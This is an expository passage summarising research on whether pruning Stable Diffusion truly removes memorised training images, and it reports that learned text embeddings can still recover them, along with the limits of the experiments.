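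Redundancy in a real network is easier to test with memorised pictures, which are training images that a model reproduces almost exactly. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods and then searched for text embeddings that would bring the pictures back. One method, NeMo, removes neurons from the value layers of cross-attention. The other prunes feed-forward layers using the Wanda score, as ConceptPrune does.

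| Model | Memorised pictures reproduced from their own prompts (%) | Reproduced from learned embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 98 | — |
| NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| Wanda | 0 | 72 |

Unlike most tests of erased concepts, this experiment included a control using pictures the model had not memorised. With the same limit on the search, those pictures came back at most 2% of the time, and forcing the model to reproduce an arbitrary picture took more than ten times as long. The embeddings were therefore recovering something the pruned weights still held. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches over prompts, failed to recover the memorised pictures, so a good score against it is weak evidence that pruning removed anything. Recovery was also more complete when the value layers were pruned, which fits the explanation based on location, though the two methods differ in other ways.

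Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation isn't confined to a few weights. The two pruning methods chose inconsistent weights for the same picture, and different embeddings that reproduced the same picture did so through different activations. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) had argued the opposite, because pruning based on different subsets of memorised pictures worked equally well and attempts to extract training pictures from the pruned models failed. The later result is more convincing because it found the pictures with a stronger search. The pruned versions would block the original prompts equally well if they all cut the same route from the text to the pictures but left the pictures intact.

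Kowalczuk and colleagues removed memorised pictures more reliably by training adversarially on learned embeddings and letting all the denoiser's weights change. Because this method combines wide coverage with access to every layer, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The results may also not carry over to concepts, since a concept like "church" covers many pictures rather than one. Kowalczuk and colleagues warn that removing memorised pictures and removing concepts need different methods.

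Pruning also reveals where weights were removed, because it leaves zeros in their place. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) suggest hiding these locations by replacing the zeros with small random values. Values that are too small leave the locations visible, while values that are too large interfere with the erasure.
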